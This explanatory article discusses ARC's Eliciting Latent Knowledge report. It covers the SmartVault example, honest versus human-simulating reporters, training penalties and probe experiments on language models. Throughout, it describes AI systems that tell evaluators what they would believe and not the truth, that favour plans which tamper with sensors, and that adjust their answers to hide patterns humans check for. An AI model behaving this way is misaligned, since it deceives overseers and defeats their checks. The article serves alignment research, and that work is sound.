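# What "latent knowledge" means in ARC's Eliciting Latent Knowledge report

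## The SmartVault example and what is "latent" in it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. The problem is how to train a model to answer honestly about facts that its predictions rely on but its ordinary output leaves out. The name comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in December 2021.

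Alignment researchers had discussed this difficulty for years under the name "ontology identification", the problem of matching the concepts in an AI's model of the world to the concepts in a human's. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the publication, describes the core difficulty in much the same way. The three authors considered putting "narrow ontology identification" in the title, but settled on a new term partly because they thought it would mean more to people in machine learning.

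The report starts with a simple way to build a useful AI, which is to train a model to predict what cameras will record, then search for actions whose predicted recordings look good to people. But some actions make the recordings look good regardless of what is actually happening. A model that predicts recordings well presumably contains information about what is actually happening, and the report is about how to get that information out of it.

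### How the vault works

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It is full of sensors and actuators (locks, motors, traps, and anything else a computer can operate), which together can defeat very sophisticated robberies. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the actuators together, so an AI operates them.

The core of that AI is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. A human watches predicted footage and rates it. Since nobody could watch a video for every possible plan, a second model learns to predict the human's ratings. A search procedure goes through the candidate plans, and the vault carries out the one with the best predicted rating. Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing a brute-force search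 over complete plans. A real system would use learned shortcuts and alternate between acting and observing, but they do not think this changes the argument.

Some plans, such as shutting a door, are simple enough for the owner to follow from start to finish. Many are far too complicated to follow. The arrangement is useful for these because a person who could never have designed the plan can still recognise a diamond on a pedestal.

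The problem is that the person is rating a video. A plan might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or make the camera show a stored picture while a robber empties the room. In either case, a good predictor will correctly forecast footage of a diamond, the person will give that footage the top rating, and the search will select the plan.

The SmartVault example doesn't require an AI that wants to deceive anyone. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a popular retelling, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The AI in that version learns from rewards, and because the human rewards any run that ends with a diamond on screen, training pushes it towards helping thieves tape up the photograph, even if it could easily stop them. The report's own version assumes even less, since the search only has to rank plans by a number.

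The owner wants to ask simple questions, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and whether the camera shows what is in the room. Christiano and colleagues point out that these questions concern "objective properties of the outside world", rather than what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. So we can say that the vault's AI has latent knowledge, in their sense, without assuming that it has any motive for withholding it.

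### Why not install more cameras?

Using many independent sensors, or training cameras on one another, would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues support doing so. They decline to rely on it for two reasons. First, it may stop working once the AI's plans become sophisticated enough, and ARC wants methods that would work even in the worst case, not ones that depend on luck. Second, they dislike that the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Sending someone in to look doesn't solve the problem, because a visitor is one more sensor. In the worst case, the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself.

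ARC's follow-up post, *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, responds to some readers' suggestions along these lines. One was to run experiments afterwards that would expose any tampering. The post describes a hypothetical vault full of tiny machines that have dismantled the room's contents and can fake the result of almost any test. If someone breaks an egg, for example, the machines supply the crack and the yolk. The post also considers an owner who treats a room as suspicious whenever a short series of actions would reveal evidence of tampering. If thorough tampering takes longer to undo than fresh tampering takes to carry out, the most heavily doctored room can look safer than an untouched one.

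These failures are far-fetched, and the post says only that they are possible, without estimating how likely they are. They show that nobody has an argument that cameras are enough, though cameras may still be useful. A later Alignment Research Center post, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, raises the more practical worry that developers who keep hardening their measurements may get systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

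People could also refuse to build AI that uses predicted results to choose plans humans can't understand. Christiano and colleagues reply that if such systems prove very effective, somebody will have a strong incentive to build them anyway.

### From a good prediction to "knowing"

If the owner can't get the missing fact from outside, that fact may already be inside the predictor. Eliciting Latent Knowledge argues that something in the predictor's computation must reflect the tampering, because the predictor correctly forecasts footage of a diamond after a long and complicated series of actions. If nothing in the computation reflected that the camera would stop showing the room, the predictor would base its forecast on what is in the room and predict footage of an empty pedestal.

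Christiano and colleagues put "know" in quotation marks when they make this argument, and they present it as what "intuitively seems" to be the case. The caution is justified. A predictor that forecast a diamond every time would also be right about this plan, and it would know nothing. The inference gets its force from the contrast with other plans, where the camera is intact, the diamond goes missing and the same predictor correctly forecasts an empty pedestal. Even then, the argument shows that the computation is sensitive to tampering, which is less than people usually mean by knowledge. (The report has a longer list of informal criteria for that.)

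To show where the predictor would hold the unreported fact, the report supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means the second variable depends on the first. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical treatment of the problem, gives the standard definition, in which the arrows never form a loop and the probability of any complete combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given the variables that point to it.

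Four variables are enough for a toy vault. A is the plan of action, T is whether anyone tampers with the camera, D is whether the diamond is present at the end, and C is what the camera shows. The plan affects both T and D, and these two together settle C:

P(A, T, D, C) = P(A) × P(T | A) × P(D | A) × P(C | T, D)

In an example with made-up numbers, a tampered camera always shows a diamond, and an intact one shows whatever is there. Locking the door involves no tampering and keeps the diamond safe 90% of the time. A complicated alternative plan leads to tampering 95% of the time and leaves the diamond in place only 10% of the time.

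| Plan | Camera tampered with | Diamond present | Camera shows a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Complicated plan | 95% | 10% | 95.5% |

The last figure, 0.955, is the probability that the camera shows a diamond. It is the sum of the probability that someone has tampered with the camera (0.95) and the probability that nobody has and the diamond is really there (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). The human sees only this last column, so the complicated plan wins. But the predictor had to use the tampering column to calculate it. The latent knowledge in this example is the predictor's estimate that the most likely outcome, at 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, is that someone has tampered with the camera and it shows a diamond that is gone.

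The net in the report works the same way on a larger scale. Its variables range from whether the diamond is in the room down to the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor fixes the values for the first part of the video and for the actions, calculates the probabilities of everything else, and outputs only the probabilities for the second part.

Once someone has tampered with the camera, the footage no longer depends on the diamond, so a predictor that only had to predict the footage could infer T without working out D. Good prediction is therefore stronger evidence that the predictor knows about the tampering than that it knows the diamond is missing. Christiano and colleagues word their claim about the net accordingly, saying that the tampering "must be reflected somehow in the inferred joint distribution". In their test case the predictor also computes the other variables, including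 D, but a real network might not.

ARC expects a real network to be a mess of heuristics and correlations, with different kinds of model for different situations, rather than a tidy Bayes net. It defends the simplification because a predictor could work like a Bayes net, at least in part, and a training method that is supposed to work for any predictor has to work for this one.

A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Friedl and colleagues use, gives some reason to think that good prediction generally requires an accurate internal model. According to the theorem, in almost all environments, the closer an agent comes to choosing optimally under every possible change to its surroundings, the closer its internal model must be to the true causal structure. The theorem assumes that the best choice depends on the state of the world and that the choice affects only the agent's payoff.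 These assumptions fit forecasts better than they fit the vault's own actions.

"Every possible change" is a demanding condition, though, and there is a well-known case on the other side. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a model learned to predict the paths of planets very accurately. The paper then tested how the model extrapolated from small amounts of new data, and found no tendency towards Newtonian mechanics. The force law recovered from the model's predictions was nonsense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which set out to explain the failure, reports that it persisted with training sets as large as 20 billion tokens (the small units into which such models divide their data).

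The planet-predicting model predicted well without using gravity, a hidden cause of the motion in its data. Tampering is similarly a hidden cause of what the vault's camera shows, and a vault predictor might also predict well using only regularities such as "after actions like these, the picture doesn't change". Something in the predictor would still vary with tampering, at least across the situations where its forecasts are good. But accuracy alone doesn't settle whether this amounts to the idea of a camera that no longer shows the room.

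### The reporter, and two meanings of "latent"

The report pictures the predictor as working in two stages: it figures out what is going on, and then it turns the result into a video. The proposal is to attach a second output, which machine-learning researchers call a "head", at the point where the first stage ends. This is the reporter. It shares all of the predictor's work on what is happening in the vault, and it produces answers to questions in ordinary language where the original output produces footage. In the toy vault, an honest reporter would supply the two middle columns of the table. The owner would not need to understand how the tampering worked. A "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would be reason enough to throw the plan out. (Getting an honest one is the hard part, since training may just as well produce a reporter that says whatever a person watching the video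 would believe.)

"Latent" has two meanings here. In the report's opening pages, it means *unstated*. The predictor "knows" facts that the camera doesn't show and that would change the owner's verdict. The technical meaning in machine learning is *internal*. A latent variable is one that a model uses to account for its data but that does not appear in the data.

The technical meaning turns up in an appendix, where Christiano and colleagues spell out one way to build the predictor, as a variational autoencoder. This is a network that squeezes its account of a situation into a list of numbers, z, and produces its output from z alone. One part of the network guesses z from the early footage and the actions. Another part guesses z with the later footage in view as well, and a third turns z into footage. Training maximises a standard lower bound on how probable the model makes the footage that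 really followed:

log P(after | before, action) ≥ E[log P(after | z)] − KL(hindsight guess ‖ advance guess)

The first term on the right measures how well z accounts for the later footage, averaged over values of z drawn from the hindsight guess. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so the second term penalizes the hindsight guess for differing from the forecast.

A fact can be latent in one sense and not in the other. The colour of the vault's walls may well be encoded in z, but it is also visible in the video. The robber's name is not in the video and very probably not in z either, in which case there is nothing to elicit. ELK is about facts that are encoded in z but not visible in the video. More recent writing tends to treat the two senses as one. For instance, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a model whose internal features track the truth while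 its outputs target whatever the evaluator can currently observe.

Friedl and colleagues also point out that the report never specifies *for whom* the knowledge is latent. They take it to mean hidden from whoever is asking, whether or not the AI observes the fact directly. In one of their examples, a drone sends its camera and laser-scanner readings to a human operator, so the operator and the drone's AI have the same data. Neither observes the shapes of the surrounding objects directly, but the AI can infer them from laser readings that the operator can't interpret. Similarly, the SmartVault's predictor doesn't observe the tampering directly. It has the early footage and the list of actions, which the owner could also look at, but it can draw a conclusion from them that the owner can't.

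In the appendix's design, the reporter works directly from z. During training, it gets a z from the hindsight guess, and a human who has seen the actions and both parts of the video grades its answer. The human has no way to check anything z contains beyond what the actions and video show.

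## Two ways a reporter can answer: direct translator and human simulator

Because a human grades the reporter's answers in training, two different kinds of reporter can earn good grades. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has worked out about the vault. A *human simulator* reports what it predicts a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video.

### The two procedures

Christiano and colleagues suppose that humans also reason with a Bayes net, whose variables stand for familiar things such as where the diamond is. To label a training example, a person infers how likely each value of each variable is and answers using the variables the question is about.

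The direct translator uses the predictor's variables to fill in the human's. Suppose the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has a variable for each position (x, y, z) that records what is there. The translator searches the positions until it finds the diamond, then sets the human's variable to the option that covers that position. It then answers the question from the human's variables, as the human would.

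This is easy because positions correspond to places. In the general case, Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't specify the translating functions precisely, or even say why we should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because both correspond somehow to reality, so it should be possible to translate from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human's net.

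The human simulator takes only the early footage, the plan and the predicted later footage from the predictor. It enters these in the human's net and runs the human's inference. Suppose a robber has taken the diamond and left a perfect picture of it in front of the camera. The direct translator finds no diamond at the pedestal's coordinates and reports it gone, while the human simulator finds a diamond in the video and reports it safe.

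### A worked case: 1% against 25%

Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Over some range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

Some of these plans have an innocent-looking feature, X. For example, the plan might read the same location in a computer's memory over and over, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and eventually the camera. The predictor has learned this mechanism, so given X it assigns tampering a probability of 49%. A human may notice X but doesn't see why it matters, and still assigns tampering a probability of 1%. Both assign a probability of 1% to the vault really protecting the diamond.

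The predictor estimates that, out of 100 runs with feature X, 49 will involve tampering, 1 a real rescue, and 50 a visible theft. This ignores the rare runs in which the vault both tampers and stops the robber. The direct translator reports the predictor's estimate, so it puts the chance that the diamond is safe at 1%.

The human simulator starts from the footage. In the 50 runs that show an empty pedestal, it concludes that the diamond is gone. In the 50 that show a diamond, it reasons as a human would: either the vault stopped the robber or someone tampered with the camera, and the human thinks these equally unlikely. So it gives each explanation half the probability:

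P(safe, according to the human simulator) = 50% × 1/(1 + 1) + 50% × 0 = 25%

| Given feature X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | 1% | 25% |
| Camera tampered with | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond visibly stolen | 50% | 50% |

The human simulator's 25% comes from applying a human's interpretation to footage that the predictor forecast using knowledge the human lacks. A human judging X unaided would say 1%. For an average plan, the same calculation gives about 1% (half of 2%). Adding X raises the simulator's answer to 25%, although the diamond is no safer. A search that ranked plans by the simulator's answers would therefore favour plans that corrupt the camera, which is the problem the reporter was supposed to solve.

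### Why easy questions don't separate them

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it only questions that people can answer confidently. Christiano and colleagues imagine letting a weak AI run the vault, so that humans can follow everything it does and any tampering is easy to see. The hope is that a reporter trained on these cases will also answer honestly in harder ones. They think this is plausible at first sight, because the predictor already had to understand the situation, and translating that understanding might be the most natural way to answer.

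But humans are right about what happened in the easy cases used for training, so the two reporters give the same answers to every training question. They therefore get the same *loss*, the error score that training is meant to lower by adjusting the reporter's parameters step by step (a method called gradient descent). This means the loss alone doesn't determine which of the two reporters training produces.

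Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this. They call the human simulator an "evaluation simulator" because the grader need not be human. Their theorem concerns graders that make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. With such a grader, a training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training may produce the evaluation simulator. In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's accurate labels to judge whether code is correct. "Correct" and "correct in the engineer's opinion" fit the labels equally well, and they differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to spot.

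The proof assumes that the humans and the AI divide the world into the same variables, so the difficulty arises even when the AI's variables don't need translating into human ones. The proof does not show that training *will* produce the simulator, and it does not rule out methods that favor one reporter over the other based on something other than its answers.

Labelling errors make training more likely to favour the human simulator. Suppose a clever trick fools the labellers in 3 cases out of 10,000. The human simulator reproduces all 10,000 labels, including the 3 wrong ones, while the direct translator answers correctly every time and is penalised in those 3 cases. The simulator gains from errors that follow from how people think, but not from random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, because it can't predict them. Friedl and colleagues prove the corresponding result that if the grader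 makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is the evaluation simulator.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give such errors. Christiano and colleagues interpret an earlier essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, as treating them as the main obstacle. They set errors aside themselves, partly because even perfect labels would not determine which reporter training produces, and partly because they see several ways to reduce errors. For example, training could penalize an answer only when a human is confident that some alternative is clearly better. They also expect that a method that favoured the honest reporter given perfect labels would tolerate a few wrong ones. If it needed 10,000 examples, it could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

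### Better labels and stronger simulators

One response is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the observer. A trusted person could operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person might think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer will then give a wrong answer, and training will penalize it.

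Unfortunately, a reporter can simulate a more careful human. Any person could understand flaw number 9 once someone pointed it out, so the reporter can check for all hundred flaws, or more generally do the best inference it can within the human's net. It will then miss the operator's tampering only when the predictor misses it too, in which case the direct translator is also wrong. The two reporters therefore do equally well on the training data again. They differ once the vault's AI finds an attack that the human's net can't represent, such as one that corrupts memory through physical principles no human understands.

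Extending human understanding may not be enough to rule out a human simulator. Researchers have proposed ways of using AI to do this, such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which people with AI helpers break hard questions into easier ones. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work. Even so, gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than hypothesis and experiment would need. Predicting how a protein folds, for instance, may take far less computation than explaining why it folds that way. They want a solution that takes only a little more computation than training the vault's AI without safeguards, and within that limit the AI may know things that the best human-understandable science doesn't cover. A reporter that simulates humans equipped with that science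 will pass every check those humans can devise, but still miss attacks that depend on what only the AI knows.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* is a recent attempt to get past the limits of the available graders. It trains a language model with oversight of varying quality, conditions the model on that quality, and at deployment asks for what an ideal evaluator would want. The method relies on the model extrapolating beyond the best evaluator used in training. The model might extrapolate to the truth, but it might instead extrapolate to what the best attainable evaluator would believe, because both fit the training data.

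The report's last and most ambitious data strategy is *imitative generalization*. It searches for the change to the human's net that would let humans make the best predictions, and people then use the improved net to label examples. In the best case, humans end up with a model as good as the AI's. But the best net may no longer contain a variable for "diamond" or "robber". Without those variables, a person could use the net to predict footage perfectly and still not know how to label where the diamond is.

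Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the AI's concepts don't correspond to the human's. Their textbook case is a human who thinks in terms of solid objects and an AI that thinks in terms of atoms. An AI might also predict how a society will behave by modelling how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants. They find such tidy mismatches useful as examples but worry more about messy ones, in which the AI's model has no parts that a human would recognise as concepts. As evidence that this could happen, they cite large language models, in which people can recognise some internal structures but fail to recognise many others.

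They think translation may still be possible. If aliens gave us the program that simulates our universe, we might match its parts to everyday objects much faster than we could have discovered its rules, and the right match might be obvious once we found it. But nobody has described a way to recognise the right match that works for every neural net. They are also unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty this accounts for, and say it could be 50% or 5%.

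### Penalties on how the reporter works

If no set of labels separates the two reporters, training could look at how a reporter computes its answers. The usual way is to add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = error on the questions + λ × penalty

Here λ sets how much the penalty counts. When both reporters answer every training question correctly, their errors are equal, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would always be lower for the direct translator.

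*Complexity* seems promising because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's variables to the human's. But the simulator's size depends only on the human's net. The dictionary grows with the predictor's net and with the distance between the two sets of concepts, so for a large enough predictor the penalty favours the simulator. (They work through a case of this in the Game of Life, a simple grid world.)

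Penalising *computing time* might favour the translator, because it can look up results that the predictor has already calculated, whereas the simulator has to run human inference afresh. But in a net with 10 trillion variables, the translator may have to look up a vast number of them. If the training questions don't require difficult human inference, the simulator's computing time stays fixed as the predictor grows, while the translator's keeps increasing. Christiano and colleagues consider this failure less conclusive than the others, since somebody might construct training questions that require so much human inference that translation is faster.

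A subtler approach is to penalize a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late, or "downstream". The predictor presumably works out that the robber has taken the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so a direct translator can answer from earlier variables. A human simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes last. For example, if the robber puts up a fake screen that later rips, the simulator needs to know about the rip to predict what the human will believe. The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera so that no one will ever notice anything, and only then decides whether to steal. The predictor can then tell that the human will believe the diamond is safe before it can tell whether the diamond is safe, so the penalty would favor the human simulator.

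Christiano and colleagues also consider comparing answers across many inputs, which is where the example with feature X comes from. When the footage shows a diamond, the human simulator treats tampering and a real rescue as rival explanations, so across many runs its answers about the two are more negatively correlated than the direct translator's. Training could penalize that pattern, but a reporter could learn which patterns humans check for and adjust its answers to hide them. Christiano and colleagues think such a reporter could need less computation than an honest one, though they call their argument "very far from watertight". Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar strategy against a proposal to reward varied answers, in which the reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose among the stories a human would find believable.

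These counterexamples show that each penalty can fail, but they don't show that it usually will. If Christiano and colleagues had to use a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties and treat a plan as suspect if *any* of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training and then fails is most likely saying what a human would have said, so a report of tampering deserves attention even if most reporters disagree.

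### Testing easy-to-hard training on language models

Experiments can test how often real training produces something like a human simulator. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models for this purpose in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They further trained eight language models separately on each of twelve sets of true-or-false questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt but makes a systematic mistake when the name is Bob. In the addition questions, for instance, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

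The reporter in these experiments is a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads an answer from the model's activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output). Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. They point out that a probe trained this way could learn to track either the right answer or whatever the model is about to output, because the two are the same when Alice is in the prompt. This resembles the ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator, with Bob's mistakes corresponding to a fooled human's beliefs.

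Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best easy-to-hard method averaged 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between them. Probes on the middle layers tended to match the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's false output. This gives some practical support to the idea of avoiding downstream variables, though that idea fails in the worst case.

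The set-up is artificial, and a single pair of names leaves an obvious cue. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used many names for each role, and detecting Bob-like behaviour became harder on most tasks.

A more recent experiment used a test that differed more from the training questions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on labelled statements that one number is larger than another, then tested it on sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious. The probe had never seen a labelled command, but it reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. With the 8-billion-parameter version, it reached only 0.67.

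They also tested what happens when something other than truth stands out. They gave the 8-billion-parameter model one right and one wrong solution to each school mathematics problem, and the prompt stated that a character agreed with one of them, picked at random. Most of the methods, including some that use no labels, lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, on political statements, the prompt asked which ones were factually correct, but the number-trained probe's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. A probe that picks up a character's opinion makes the kind of mistake that Christiano, Cotra and Xu were worried about, although it isn't a full human simulator because it doesn't work out what anyone would infer. Training on easy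 questions did not prevent this mistake.

Failures in such tests are more informative about the worst case than successes. ARC wants a method that works for any predictor, so one clear failure is enough to reject a method. A success shows that these particular models store the truth in a form that a very simple probe can read. The hard case for ELK is a predictor in which translation is more complicated than simulating a human, and a good score on Llama 3.1 is no evidence about that case.

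The experimenters also need to know the right answers to score a probe, so their "hard" questions are ones that somebody can already check, unlike the questions where a reporter would be most useful. Canavan and colleagues warn that when nobody has the answers, an inadequate method may show no problems until it fails catastrophically.

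## Judging whether the model knew: criteria in place of a definition

ELK is only about the reporter's wrong answers to questions where the model knew the right answer. If a thief fools the predictor too, an honest reporter will wrongly say that the diamond is safe, but that isn't a failure of elicitation. Anyone testing a training method therefore has to decide what the model knew.

Christiano and colleagues build this into their problem statement. It starts from an "unaligned benchmark", the model a developer would have trained without worrying about honesty, such as the SmartVault's predictor. A solution changes the model's architecture and training so that it can also answer questions in ordinary language. The new model has to cost about as much to train and run as the old one, and do its original job about as well. It must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than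 another.

A model can meet this condition and still be mistaken or ignorant. But the condition depends on the word "knows", which the report puts in quotation marks and never formally defines.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC tests ideas with a game. A *builder* proposes a training method, and a *breaker* describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how the humans label their examples. The builder says what reporter the method ought to produce in that world, and the breaker answers with a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may then object that the scenario is implausible and press for details that might reveal an inconsistency. If the objection succeeds, the breaker needs a new counterexample, and if it fails, the builder needs a new method. One round of this game was the proposal to penalize downstream variables,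 which the breaker answered with the example of a robber who disables the camera before deciding whether to steal.

The breaker's scenario can be unlikely, but the bad reporter can't be completely arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues ignore a reporter that answers correctly until the year is 2022 and then says "banana", because they think realistic training penalties would rule it out. Both players may leave details vague if they could supply them on request, as mathematicians leave a proof informal when they expect they could formalize it. ARC hopes to end up with either a method that works on paper and is ready for experiments, or a counterexample that defeats every method anyone can think of and makes ELK itself look doubtful.

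To win a round, the breaker has to argue for three things:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is a clear case of robbery. Replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years is not.
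- The model knows that the answer is wrong. This is most likely when it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

### Why the report offers no formal definition

Christiano and colleagues do without a precise definition of knowledge mainly because existing methods fail even in cases where nobody would dispute that the model knew the answer. The human simulator gives wrong answers no matter how simple the question is or how well the predictor understands the situation, so a sharper definition wouldn't fix it. They expect the field to have made significant progress by the time a method is good enough for people to argue over whether the AI "really" knew.

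ARC's researchers also don't expect a formal definition before somebody solves the problem. Until then, they write, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment", which they admit is unsatisfying. They think it is hard even to say what a definition should do without a concrete case that needs one.

This approach works better for rejecting methods than for accepting them. To accept a method, someone has to be satisfied that no clear failures remain, and then only disputed cases are left to examine. Christiano and colleagues would consider getting that far a very promising step, and they think it might even be good enough for safe deployment.

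### Seven criteria and a swapped diamond

An appendix to the report lists seven features that together suggest a model knew a better answer. For example, suppose the vault carries out a plan that drops the diamond through a hatch and replaces it with a piece of cubic zirconia. The fake would fool a person watching the video, but it bends light a little differently. The predictor correctly forecasts the footage, including the glints. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the reporter says, "Yes, it is still there."

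1. *The question is unambiguously about something in the real world.* It asks where a particular stone is. Its meaning is just as plain here as it was in the training examples.
2. *The two answers are very different.* "Yes" and "no" clearly are. If the reporter gave probabilities, 95% against 5% would qualify, but 52% against 48% probably wouldn't.
3. *The thing in question has observable effects that humans roughly understand.* People know that a diamond on a pedestal shows up on camera and that a visitor could pick it up. They don't need to understand the hatch.
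4. *The AI understands how people use the relevant words.* It can predict that people who heard about the swap would say the diamond was gone. It also answers correctly when a theft is obvious, at least if training rewards it for doing so.
5. *The thing in question matters to the model's training loss.* Across many plans, what the camera records depends on whether the diamond is there, so a forecast that scores well in one case scores badly in the other.
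6. *Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the thing in question, and that correlation lowers the loss.* In a Bayes net, this could be the variable for what is on the pedestal. If someone scrambled its values, the forecasts would get worse.
7. *On this particular input, the model's output scores much better in the real world than it would have if the reporter's answer had been right, and the same internal feature is the reason.* The predictor forecast the glints of cubic zirconia. If the diamond had stayed put, that forecast would have been wrong.

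The example meets the seventh criterion because of the glints. Suppose the fake matches the diamond in every pixel. If the hatch had jammed and the diamond had stayed, the footage would have been identical and the forecast just as accurate, so the example no longer clearly meets the criterion. Most people would still say a predictor that had worked through the swap step by step knew the diamond was gone. Christiano and colleagues ask only for "some kind of counterfactual" and don't specify which one.

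The criteria can be loose because the report doesn't offer them as necessary conditions for knowledge. It also says that ARC doesn't know how to define them, or test whether they hold, for an arbitrary situation. Meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee knowledge either. A breaker might find an example that meets all seven where the model still doesn't seem to have known, and the builder could then argue that it didn't. An example that clearly meets all seven is therefore compelling but not conclusive evidence against a method.

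In the game, the breaker invents the predictor and so can stipulate that it meets the criteria about the model's internals. Everyone then knows which variable represents the diamond and what it does. With a real network, someone would have to find the feature that represents the diamond and show that the predictions depend on it.

### A harder case: no variable for the theft

Suppose the predictor is the cruder kind mentioned earlier, which relies only on regularities such as "after these commands, the picture stays the same". In its training data, these commands always freeze the camera and a thief then takes the diamond, but the predictor has no variable for either event. The reporter's answer is that the diamond is still there.

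The question is still clear, and the answer is still wrong. But although the part of the network that detects the commands is perfectly correlated with theft in the training data, the correlation isn't robust. If someone issued the commands with no thief around, the detector would respond the same way and the diamond would stay. The forecast would be equally accurate either way. The builder therefore has a good case that this predictor didn't know about the theft, and the breaker would need another example.

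The verdict is less clear if the owner asks whether the camera is showing the room. The commands always freeze the camera, so the detector tracks that fact rather well. Suppose the predictor has two hundred such rules, each for a different way of disabling the camera, and nothing that connects them. Each rule is correlated with tampering and lowers the loss. The criteria don't settle whether the rules together count as *a feature* that tracks tampering.

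The crude predictor also shows that solving ELK would guarantee little. A reporter that said "yes" in this case might satisfy the problem statement even though the owner would still lose the diamond.

### Narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues minimize such disputes by restricting which questions count. *Narrow elicitation* covers only questions that already mean something to the human and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. The AI therefore doesn't have to teach anyone new concepts. The Alignment Research Center similarly describes the goal as honest answers to "straightforward" questions. Two borderline cases in the report show what this restriction includes and excludes.

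In one example, an AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, and a person asks whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI's model may have nothing that corresponds to a single lasting object, but the AI should still say yes, because "the same chair" is how the person explains why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. If somebody secretly swapped in a lookalike at 7:05, saying that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it would be plainly wrong. That explanation would also be wrong if somebody replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time. People could then argue about whether it was the "same" chair, but the owner would still need to know why things look normal.

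The other case involves people who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party. Ideally, the AI would say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people use miasma to explain. If someone had poisoned the guests, it should say that miasma was not the cause. But Christiano and colleagues would never accept a case about miasma as a counterexample, because the human theory is too poor to support unambiguous statements. They consider finding the right answer in such cases a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

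*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests that narrow answers may be enough for safety. If AI keeps people alive and well and gives them room to become wiser, they can settle the harder questions later. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong. But no narrow question would expose some kinds of manipulation. For example, a brilliant marketer might pick a ten-second advertisement that leads the viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. The report has only a tentative plan for dealing with this.

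### Footnote 15 and the Game of Life

To call an answer wrong, the breaker also needs to know the right translation. Christiano and colleagues admit in footnote 15 of the report that they can't specify the translating functions. They continue anyway because a counterexample needs only one case in which the right translation is clear, and they can construct such cases. If a method worked in all of them, they could start looking for cases where it isn't clear what the reporter should say.

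The report's most precise case uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead in the next step. In the example, this grid is all of physics. The inhabitants can't see individual cells, only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000.

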